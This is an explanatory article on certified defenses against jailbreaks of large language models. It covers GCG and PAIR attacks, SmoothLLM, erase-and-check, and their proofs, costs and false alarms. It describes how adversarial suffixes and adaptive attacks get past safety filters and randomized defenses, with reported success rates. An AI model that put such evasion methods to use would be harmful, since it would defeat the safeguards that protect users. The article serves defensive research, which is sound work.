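# Certified robustness against jailbreaks of large language models

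## What a robustness certificate promises

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a machine-learning system will keep giving the same output no matter how an attacker alters its input within stated limits. Researchers first developed such guarantees for image classifiers. Since 2023, several groups have tried to extend them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These groups aim to stop jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give a harmful answer its developers trained it to refuse.

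### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Models learn these probabilities from vast amounts of web text, some of it dangerous or abusive, so developers train them further, often on human judgements of which answers are acceptable, until they decline harmful requests. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example in which a user asks how to make an explosive from household materials, and the model apologizes and declines. The model can still produce the harmful text after this training, and a jailbreak gets it to do so.

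Some attacks leave the harmful request as it is and add an adversarial suffix, a string that usually looks like gibberish and comes from an automated search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Other attacks rewrite the request itself in fluent, persuasive language. One example is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023). The difference matters for certificates because a suffix adds a countable number of tokens in a known place, while a rewriting may keep hardly any of the original tokens. Rewritings are also more common. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, found that most published attacks manipulate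 the wording of the whole prompt and need only the access that any user has.

Most experiments on certified defenses use AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues wrote to test GCG. The requests cover themes such as threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal advice. The original paper describes 500 requests, but the commonly used version has 520 (*ALTSTEER*, 2026). Many are nearly the same, and *HarmBench* (2024), a later benchmark, counted only 58 distinct behaviors in AdvBench after merging rephrasings. A high score on AdvBench is therefore evidence about far fewer than 520 different kinds of request.

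The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempted jailbreaks that produce a harmful answer. Human and automatic judges differ on which answers are harmful, so success rates from papers with different judges are hard to compare. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and responses, then compared the experts' majority vote with several automatic judges. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 88% of the pairs. The rule-based judge from the GCG paper agreed on 80%, but it counted 23% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, counted only 7% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks but missed 47% of the jailbreaks.

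### Empirical and certified defenses

An empirical defense has survived the attacks tried on it so far. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every attack in a threat model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The threat model is the exact set of changes that an attacker is assumed to be able to make.

Gibberish filters show the weakness of empirical defenses. GCG suffixes look so unlike normal writing that a filter can catch them by measuring how improbable the text is. Kumar and colleagues point out that later attacks got past such filters by generating suffixes that read naturally. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack, and it is the test that empirical defenses most often fail.

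Researchers had already seen this happen with images. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. From about 2014 many groups proposed defenses, and other groups kept breaking them. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defenses from a single conference. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following the gradient, the direction of change in the input that most increases the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defenses relied on making the gradient useless, but the adversarial examples still existed. By estimating the gradient better, they broke six of the seven completely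 and one partly.

By 2020, nearly all designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses before publishing, but these tests were not enough to establish robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they examined, almost all of which their designers had tested this way. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and most of the defenses turned out to add no robustness.

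Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. That takes a proof, because testing cannot show it. Their study of defenses from one conference left out two because they came with proofs.

### Randomized smoothing on images

Randomized smoothing is the certificate that carried over most readily to other fields. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) put it into its standard form. The method starts from any existing image classifier, called the base classifier. To label an image, it makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, it tends to mask that change.

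The proof turns this intuition into a number, the certified radius:

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label with probability pA and the runner-up label with probability pB. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It takes a probability and returns the point, in standard deviations from the mean, with that share of the area under the bell curve to its left. So Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The result r is a distance between images, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. No change smaller than r can alter the label that the smoothed classifier returns.

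Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an attacker limited to that radius could change one pixel by about 163 levels, or a thousand pixels by about 5 levels each. The radius grows with more noise and with a clearer majority, but heavy noise shrinks the majority by making images harder to recognize.

The reasoning behind the formula is simplest with two labels. The attacker's change shifts the cloud of noisy copies by a distance d. We know only that the base classifier labels at least a share pA of the original cloud correctly, so the proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier that meets this condition and has the fewest correct labels after the shift. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift, and its share of correct labels falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ turns a point on the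 bell curve back into a probability. With the numbers above, a shift of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to about 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote could flip. Any other base classifier that meets the condition keeps at least as large a share. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on pA, with at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. This took 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, while getting a label without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Large radii need many samples because even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about pA. Certifying a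 radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies that all agree. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough, with little loss.

The method also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for radius 0.5 correctly labeled 67% of unaltered images, and 49% of images were both correctly labeled and certified at that radius. At radius 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

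A certificate guarantees only that the output is stable, and a stable output can be wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns one label for every image with the same confidence. It would receive a certificate for every image and be useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong label. Certified accuracy is therefore the better measure, because it counts only correct outputs. For a jailbreak defense, it is the share of harmful test prompts that the defense is guaranteed to catch whatever the attacker does within the threat model.

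### What changes with text

Gaussian noise has no direct counterpart in text. It can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a token is an entry in a list, with nothing halfway between two entries. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) names this as a main obstacle and adds that some of the input, such as the developer's instructions to the model, has to stay fixed for the application to work. Defenses for text therefore use other kinds of randomness, such as changing characters or deleting tokens, and measure an attack by how many characters or tokens it changes.

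Language models also differ from image classifiers in their output. An image classifier chooses one label from a list, which makes votes easy to count, but a language model can word the same refusal in many ways. Seferis and colleagues therefore sort the answers into harmful and harmless and certify that label. Another option is to certify a safety filter, a classifier that labels the prompt harmful or safe before the model answers. In both cases the guarantee covers a classifier's labels, even when those labels are wrong.

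The hardest change to deal with is that attackers have more freedom. A limit on the size of the change made sense for images, because a photograph of a cat altered until it shows a dog is no longer an attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that jailbreaks have no such limit, since a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt looked like. As Kumar and colleagues note, the person typing the prompt wants the harmful answer and does not care whether a suffix added to it looks strange, and the suffix can be longer than the request. Attackers can also combine methods. When GCG suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers behind GCG spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and got nearly all of them through.

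Rando and colleagues see "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations" while nobody can define harm formally or put bounds on the attacker. Kumar and colleagues argue that defending against jailbreaks is easier in one respect. An animal classifier has to resist changes from any label to any other, but a safety filter only has to stop harmful prompts from passing as safe, because hardly anyone would work to get a harmless prompt refused. They argue that a defense built around this fact can have much stronger guarantees than ordinary smoothing. The two positions overlap, since Rando and colleagues also recommend work on narrow, well-defined versions of the problem, such as limiting the number of tokens an attacker can add. The value of such a limit depends on how many real attacks stay within it, and PAIR-style rewrites mostly do not.

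### Four questions for each certificate

In the paper that introduced the SmoothLLM defense, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed that a defense should stop attacks both empirically and provably, leave ordinary answers intact, run efficiently and work with any model. Four similar questions help compare certificates.

A robustness certificate applies only to the types of attack covered by its proof. For example, a guarantee against 20 extra tokens at the end of a prompt does not cover 20 tokens scattered through it, or a paraphrase.

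Some robustness proofs rely only on a count of how a classifier votes, while others also rely on a possibly false assumption about how attacks behave.

The defense requires extra runs of the model for every prompt and may reduce benign utility, meaning how well the defended model serves harmless requests.

A correct proof cannot fail inside its own threat model. If an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of how the defense works, succeeds anyway, then either an assumption did not hold or the attack used a kind of change that the threat model left out.

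## SmoothLLM: voting over randomly altered prompts

SmoothLLM adapts randomized smoothing to prompts. Robey and colleagues based it on the observation that changing a small share of the characters in a GCG suffix often cut the attack's success rate more than tenfold. The automated search produces a string that works only in nearly its exact form, so a few random typos tend to disable it. An ordinary sentence usually stays readable with the same number of typos.

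### How the defense works

SmoothLLM runs around an existing model and needs neither retraining nor access to the model's internals. It handles each prompt in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Alter q% of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Have the model answer every copy, and have a judge label each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the other answers at random.

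Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of alteration. Swap changes replace characters at scattered positions with random ones, patch changes replace one unbroken block, and insert changes add random characters at scattered positions. All three can alter any part of the prompt, because the defense has no way to detect whether there is a suffix or where it starts.

The fourth step has to be able to return answers labeled as jailbreaks, because the judge also gives that label to normal answers to harmless questions. In the public code from Robey and colleagues, the judge is a list of 13 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and any answer without one of them counts as a jailbreak. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found that SmoothLLM performed better with Llama Guard as the judge, but this requires running a second language model.

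### The guarantee and its assumption

In their proof, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack suffix is k-unstable, which they define as failing exactly when k or more of its characters differ from the original. With k = 5, the suffix still works after any four characters are changed but fails after any five are. They also assume that changes to the request itself don't affect the attack. Under these assumptions, the probability that SmoothLLM returns a safe answer can be calculated by counting.

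Let the prompt have m characters, with the suffix making up the last m_S of them. SmoothLLM alters M characters in each copy, where M is q% of m, rounded down. Some of these fall in the suffix and some in the request, as if someone drew M balls of two colors from an urn without putting any back. The probability that exactly i fall in the suffix is given by the hypergeometric distribution:

Pr(i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

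Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. A random replacement can happen to be the same character as before, which has probability 1/v in an alphabet of v characters. The i altered positions therefore contain at least k real changes with probability

R(i) = Σ C(i, j) × (1 − 1/v)^j × (1/v)^(i − j), summed over j from k to i.

Multiplying the two and adding up gives α, the probability that a single altered copy gets a safe answer:

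α = Σ Pr(i) × R(i), summed over i from k to the smaller of M and m_S.

The copies are independent, so the vote is like N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. A tie counts as safe, which means that half the tosses are enough:

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

The formula for Pr(i) follows Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i), which a small example shows is a mistake. If a prompt has three characters, two of them in the suffix, and the defense alters one, the chance of hitting the suffix is 2/3. The formula above gives this value, but the printed one gives 1/3. For prompts of realistic length, the printed version would make the guarantee practically zero. Robey and colleagues report high guarantees, so the mistake is probably in the write-up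 and not in their calculations.

For Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the GCG prompts in their experiments averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With an alphabet of 100 characters and N = 10 copies, the formulas give these results:

| k | q | Characters altered per copy | α | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 8 | 50% | 62% |
| 5 | 10% | 16 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 12 | 10% | 16 | 9% | 0.1% |
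| 12 | 20% | 33 | over 99% | nearly 100% |

Voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely. When α, the chance that one copy is safe, is 99%, voting removes nearly all the remaining risk. But at α = 9%, it lowers the chance of a safe result from 9% to 0.1%.

The table also shows that raising k from 5 to 12 removes the guarantee at q = 10%. A suffix with k = 12 only has to keep working when 11 of its 95 characters are changed. The attacker sets k by choosing the suffix, so SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on the attacker's choice in a way that the certificate for images does not. The proof covers only suffixes already known to be fragile, and a defender who receives a new prompt cannot tell what its k is.

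The defender can respond by raising q, as the last row shows, but the model must still be able to understand the altered prompt. At q = 20%, Llama 2 often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. The keyword judge counted these replies as jailbreaks because they contained no apology, so with few copies the measured attack success rate sometimes rose as q increased.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

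In early tests without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of the AdvBench requests with Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Llama, and on about 51% with Llama 2. Robey and colleagues brought both figures below 1% using swap changes and more than six copies. Even two copies at q = 10% reduced them to 14% and 3%. Some of their main comparisons use whichever combination of N and q worked best, which slightly overstates the defense's performance because an operator has to choose the settings before seeing the attack.

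PAIR was harder to stop. The next table gives attack success rates in percent for SmoothLLM, with N = 10 and q = 5%, on JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests. It also includes the perplexity filter, a much simpler defense that filters out gibberish.

| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
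| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On GCG, the attack that the proof covers, the filter did just as well without any extra runs of the model. SmoothLLM did better than the filter on PAIR, which the proof does not cover, but it still let through nearly half of the PAIR attacks on Vicuna and a quarter of those on GPT-4. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Robey and colleagues no longer wrote that SmoothLLM set the state of the art, only that it "offers improved robustness".

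### Costs

SmoothLLM answers N altered copies of each prompt, while an undefended model answers the prompt once. The copies can run in parallel, so the delay grows slowly. With swap changes, going from two copies to ten lengthened the time per prompt on Vicuna from about 3.7 to 4.2 seconds. GCG takes about 256,000 queries and 90 minutes or more to find one suffix, so Robey and colleagues conclude that most of the computing burden falls on the attacker. This is true for a single attack, but an attacker can reuse a working suffix without repeating the search, while the defender has to process the extra copies for every prompt, including the great majority that are harmless.

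SmoothLLM also lowers accuracy on ordinary questions, because the model answers an altered copy of the prompt. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patch changes at q = 5% and N = 20, and to 64.3% with swap changes, the kind used in the worked example above. Patch changes lowered accuracy more on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.8% to 25.6% for Llama 2 and from 33.1% to 25.8% for Vicuna. These questions have four options, so both defended models scored about the same as random guessing, although Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores on this test as particularly close.

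They consider the loss manageable up to q = 5%. In the worked example, though, q = 5% gives a guarantee of only 62% against a suffix with k = 5, and strong guarantees start at around q = 10%. An operator who keeps q low enough for decent answers may have a defense that works well in practice but has a weak certificate.

Robey and colleagues also describe a variant with a "tilted" vote, which they report restored full performance on an instruction-following test without weakening the defense. As printed, the rule treats a prompt as safe unless all N answers are jailbreaks, and when it treats a prompt as safe, it returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt. For an attack prompt, that would be the answer the attacker wanted, so the printed rule cannot have produced the low attack success rates they report for the variant. The public code contains only the ordinary majority vote, so it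 doesn't show what the variant did. Until that is known, it is hard to credit SmoothLLM with the reported gain.

### Do suffixes really fail at a fixed point?

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the k-unstable assumption directly. They generated GCG and PAIR attacks for 500 harmful prompts on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, altered a growing number of characters and recorded how often the attacks still worked. If the assumption held, a given suffix would work up to some number of changes and never beyond it. Across the prompts, they found instead that success decayed gradually and leveled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swap changes, their fitted curve is

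success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which comes to about 21% after one changed character, 6% after five and 2% after ten. Patch changes worked more slowly, leaving about 10% after ten characters. PAIR attacks generally decayed more slowly than GCG and leveled off higher, because their effect comes from the meaning of the prompt and a few wrong letters do not change that. Some of the remaining successes may be errors by the judge. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that the floor varies with how the jailbreak detector handles each model's answers.

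They call the original assumption "overly conservative", but it can also make the guarantee too high. The original formula counts every copy with fewer than k changes as jailbroken, although many of those copies fail, which makes the guarantee too low. It also counts every copy with k or more changes as safe. If some of them still jailbreak the model, the real α is smaller than the calculated one and the guarantee is too high. The second error is more serious for a certificate, because a guarantee that is too low is still true.

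Their replacement allows for it. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least k changed characters in the suffix jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. The bound then becomes

α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k altered characters fall in the suffix)

and the vote works as before. A second, tighter version also gives credit for copies with fewer than k changes, using the fitted curve. As an illustration, they take an organization that wants at least 95% protection from GCG on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 5%. The curve falls below 5% at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, they suggest N = 10. The first bound then gives an α of about 93%, which the vote raises to more than 99.99%.

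That last figure is less reliable than it looks, because the definition concerns one suffix but ε comes from an average over many. Suppose one suffix in twenty survives every alteration and the others always fail. The average success rate is 5%, as assumed, but voting does not stop the suffixes that survive, so the attacker succeeds one time in twenty instead of less than once in ten thousand. An attacker who can test suffixes will keep only those. Kumarappan and Mehrotra state that their threat model is non-adaptive, and they advise refitting the curve for each model and attack. Their certificate is more realistic than the original for attacks that have already been measured, but it still does not cover an attack designed to withstand random changes.

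### Attacks aimed at SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack. GCG uses gradients to decide which tokens to change, but SmoothLLM has no usable gradient because it picks answers at random and decides by a yes-or-no vote. Averaging the gradient over the altered copies doesn't work either, because copies with different characters split into different numbers of tokens. So they attacked a substitute version that alters whole tokens, searched for suffixes that worked on average over its random copies, and used those suffixes against the real SmoothLLM. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes.

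This is some evidence of robustness, but Athalye and colleagues broke image defenses that also blocked the gradient, and an attack on SmoothLLM need not use gradients. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) points out that methods such as PAIR, which need only the model's answers, can attack a defended model directly. The PAIR figures for SmoothLLM come from prompts prepared in advance, so they do not show what PAIR could do when aimed at the defense itself.

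Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, built a stronger variant of GCG. It searches without gradients by trying out token changes, and scores each candidate against the whole defended system instead of the bare model. It also ensures that the system splits the final prompt into the same tokens as during the search. Against Llama 3 with a perplexity filter, a 100-step version succeeded on 88% of prompts, compared with 8% when the search targeted the bare model. With up to 500 steps, the success rate was 99.3%.

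They ran the attack on 50 AdvBench prompts and counted refusals with a keyword judge. Four defenses without randomness, including the perplexity filter, had refusal rates of 0% in every case but one, which was 2%. SmoothLLM did much better, with refusal rates of 62% on Vicuna, 68% on Llama 2 and 64% on Llama 3. Still, about a third of the prompts got past it, compared with fewer than 1% in the original GCG tests. The judge may have mistaken a few confused replies for compliance.

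Chen and colleagues think the measured 62–68% overstates robustness. Their suffixes were 20 tokens long, which is enough to change the apparent request in a prompt, so they expect true robustness to be low. Random alterations make the search for suffixes noisy, because the same suffix can score well on one try and badly on the next, so the search can miss suffixes that work. On this view, the measured figure is an upper bound on robustness, and only a proof can give a lower bound. They derive such a lower bound for smoothed safety filters without assuming that attacks are fragile.

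### Independent tests from 2025 and 2026

Other groups have run SmoothLLM as a baseline in their own experiments. The results vary widely and mostly depend on the attack.

The favorable results come from 2025. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) applied SmoothLLM to four small language models that were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Success rates fell to nearly 0% for both GCG and DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction. The DeepInception result shows that altering characters can help against attacks in fluent language. *SecurityLingua* (2025) measured an average success rate of 35% without a defense and 7% with SmoothLLM, across several attacks and models. SmoothLLM also rejected about 4% of the queries in a test of ordinary tasks. The same study found that random-search attacks, which find suffixes by trial and error, often got past SmoothLLM, although Robey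 and colleagues had reported near-zero success for an attack of this kind.

Results from 2026 are weaker. Xu and colleagues ran nine attacks on Llama 3.1 with SmoothLLM in place, using GPT-5-mini and manual checks to judge the answers. Attack success rates ranged from 0% to 60% and averaged 20%. In a separate test that included harmless prompts, SmoothLLM raised the share of wrongly refused prompts only from 8% to 10%, but it also raised the attack success rate from 2.5% to 8%. Random changes to a harmful request may sometimes hide the words that would have made the model refuse.

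*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested k-instability on semantic attacks, which disguise a request through its meaning. The attacks' average success rate across six models was 13.3% with no defense and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. On two of the models, DeepSeek and Phi-4, it rose by as much as 14 percentage points. The paper argues that altering characters leaves the disguise intact, so α is close to zero for these attacks, all N copies carry the same attack, and the vote matches what the model would have done without SmoothLLM.

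Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025), who include all four designers of SmoothLLM, propose SemanticSmooth in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. It votes over semantically transformed copies of the prompt instead of copies with altered characters. They report strong robustness against GCG, PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks, with good performance on ordinary tasks. SmoothLLM's counting proof does not apply to SemanticSmooth, because the proof depends on how many characters of a suffix have changed.

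## Erase-and-check: testing a prompt with parts removed

SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only for suffixes that stop working after a few random changes. Erase-and-check needs no assumption about how an attack works. Kumar and colleagues released it in 2023 and presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. The defense puts a safety filter in front of the model and handles each prompt in three steps:

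1. Run the filter on the full prompt.
2. Delete up to d tokens in every way the threat model allows, and run the filter on each remainder.
3. If the filter flags the full prompt or any remainder, call the prompt harmful. Otherwise, call it safe.

The operator chooses d, which is the largest number of added tokens the defense should cover.

### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose a harmful request has 16 tokens and the filter flags it. An attacker adds a 12-token suffix that fools the filter into labeling the whole 28-token prompt safe. With d = 20, the defense deletes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to 20. After 12 deletions, only the original request is left. The filter flags it, and one flag is enough for the defense to treat the whole prompt as harmful. This works for any 12-token suffix, because the deletions remove all of it.

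The same argument works for every suffix of up to d tokens. Erase-and-check therefore catches the attacked version of every request that the filter catches on its own:

share of attacked requests caught ≥ share of unattacked requests the filter flags

The right-hand side is the certified accuracy. Measuring it requires no attacks, only running the filter on plain harmful requests. It is the same for every d. A larger d covers longer additions but takes more time and causes more false alarms. If the filter's answers are random, as a language model's can be, the inequality holds for the probability that a prompt is flagged.

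An experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows how much erasing tokens improves on using a filter alone. They adapted GCG to attack one of their filters directly, and 12 added tokens lowered its detection rate from 100% to zero. Erase-and-check with the same filter and a d of at least 12 still has a certified accuracy of 100% on those requests. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) object that a defense with a second model has to protect that model too. Erase-and-check partly answers this objection because, within the threat model, the filter can be wrong about every remainder except one.

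The proof treats the prompt as a list of tokens, but an attacker types characters. If a request ends in "fire" and the suffix starts with "fly", the tokenizer may turn them into the single token "firefly", so deleting tokens can't restore the exact request. The filter would probably still flag a close variant, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Randomized smoothing would take a majority vote over the same remainders. Kumar and colleagues worked out the longest suffix that such a vote could cover. If the suffix has l tokens, the full prompt and the first l − 1 remainders all contain part of it, and in the worst case the filter labels all l of them safe. The vote can still flag the prompt only if l is at most half of d, so d = 20 covers at most 10 tokens. The vote can also cover at most s − 1 suffix tokens, where s is the number of versions of the unattacked request that the filter flags,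 and s may be small because a request stops looking harmful once enough of its words are gone. On 50 AdvBench requests, even this best case for voting fell well below the certified accuracy of erase-and-check. Erase-and-check does better because its guarantee applies only to harmful prompts, and not to harmless prompts that someone alters to look harmful.

### Three threat models

Kumar and colleagues apply the method to three kinds of addition. In suffix mode, the attacker adds tokens at the end of the prompt, and in insertion mode, one unbroken block anywhere in it. In infusion mode, the attacker can scatter single tokens throughout the prompt. The same proof covers all three modes, because one of the deletions removes exactly what the attacker added.

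The number of checks is very different, though. For a prompt of n tokens, counting the full prompt as one check, the totals are:

- Suffix: 1 + d
- Insertion: 1 + Σ (n − j + 1), summed over block lengths j from 1 to d
- Infusion: Σ C(n, i), summed over i from 0 to d

| Threat model | Tokens covered (d) | Checks for a 40-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 20 | 21 |
| Insertion | 20 | 611 |
| Infusion | 6 | about 4.6 million |

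Infusion allows the most freedom in where tokens go, but it requires so much computation that it can cover only a few of them. A guarantee for six scattered tokens does not cover an ordinary 20-token GCG suffix. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scattered its tokens, and included infusion to show that the method could handle one. Insertion mode can also handle several inserted blocks, but the number of checks grows roughly as (nd)^k for k blocks. In a test on 30 safe prompts, the defense was slower and less accurate when it checked for two blocks instead of one.

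### Certified accuracy

Kumar and colleagues built two filters. The first is Llama 2, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It flagged 92% of the 520 AdvBench requests, so its certified accuracy is 92% in all three modes. The second is DistilBERT, a small language model they trained further to separate safe prompts from harmful ones. It flagged all 120 harmful test prompts, so its certified accuracy is 100%.

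The second figure, a perfect score on 120 test prompts, is limited evidence of the filter's accuracy. Those prompts and the 400 harmful training prompts both came from AdvBench, where many requests are near-duplicates. Even if the 120 were an independent random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%. More importantly, the strength of the theorem's guarantee in practice depends on the filter's accuracy on the requests users actually send, which a test on AdvBench may not reveal.

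Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to verify filters directly. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and examined the internal numbers each one computes just before its decision. In the space of those numbers, they drew boxes around known harmful prompts and checked whether the classifier labeled everything inside as harmful. All three classifiers failed for every box tried, despite high scores on ordinary tests. A point inside a box may not match any prompt that a person could type, so these failures are not necessarily working jailbreaks. But they show that a high test score is weaker evidence than a proof, and erase-and-check relies on a test score for its filter.

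### False alarms

A filter that flagged every prompt would have a certified accuracy of 100% and would make the model useless. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) describes a defense with a similar problem. It failed on only 1 of 321 prepared attacks but refused every request in AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. Certified accuracy therefore means little without the share of safe prompts that the filter lets through.

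Because one flag is enough to label a prompt harmful, every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the filter wrongly flags a harmless text 0.1% of the time, independently at each check. The chance of at least one false alarm in c checks is then 1 − 0.999^c, which is about 2% for 21 checks, 46% for 611, and nearly 100% for 4.6 million.

The measured rates are much better than that. In suffix mode with d = 20, 97% of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2's pass rate fell faster with d in insertion mode, where Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to d = 12. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of safe prompts in insertion mode with d = 30, and 99.2% in infusion mode with d = 6.

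Training explains much of the difference. The remainders of a safe prompt are often broken sentences, which are rare in an ordinary filter's training data. Kumar and colleagues therefore added shortened safe prompts, labeled as safe, to DistilBERT's training data, making them with the same deletions each mode uses. They did not add shortened harmful prompts, because a piece of a harmful request may be harmless. The good results also show that errors are far from independent. Remainders of the same prompt resemble each other, so a filter that classifies one correctly tends to classify the others correctly too.

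However, the test prompts were easy. ChatGPT wrote them when asked for "safe and useful prompts", and they cover subjects such as Marie Curie's life or supply and demand. They were also short, averaging about 14 tokens. A 14-token prompt contains only 105 blocks that the defense could delete in insertion mode, compared with 610 in a 40-token prompt at d = 20. The reported rates may not hold for longer prompts or for harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

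Some false alarms would remain even with a perfect filter. A programmer might ask, "How do I kill a child process in Linux?", meaning how to stop a program started by another program. In suffix mode, erase-and-check also tests the shortened prompt "How do I kill a child", which the filter should flag. Training the filter to accept this fragment would make it accept the same words as a request. These false alarms follow from the guarantee itself, because if the filter flags a request, erase-and-check must flag every prompt made of that request plus up to d allowed tokens, including harmless prompts. In the broader modes, even deleting the word "not" can turn a question about avoiding harm into one about causing it.

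### Running time and faster versions

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) calls erase-and-check promising in theory but criticizes its computing cost as exponential. That is accurate for infusion, but in suffix mode the number of checks grows only in line with d. The choice of filter matters as well. In suffix mode, DistilBERT was up to 20 times faster than Llama 2, and in insertion mode it took at most 0.3 seconds per prompt on one data-center graphics processor. The infusion results with DistilBERT show how quickly the time can grow:

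| Most tokens deleted | Safe prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

These times are also for the short test prompts. With d = 6, a 40-token prompt needs about 700 times as many checks as a 14-token one.

Kumar and colleagues reply that many applications don't need a certificate and would do better with a faster defense that works well in tests. They propose three, all using the DistilBERT filter. RandEC checks a random sample of the remainders. GreedyEC repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most increases the filter's harmful score. GradEC gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and uses gradients to find weights that make the prompt look harmful, then deletes the tokens with low weights. They tested these versions on suffixes of up to 20 tokens that GCG had optimized against the filter:

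| Version | Setting | Attacks detected | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
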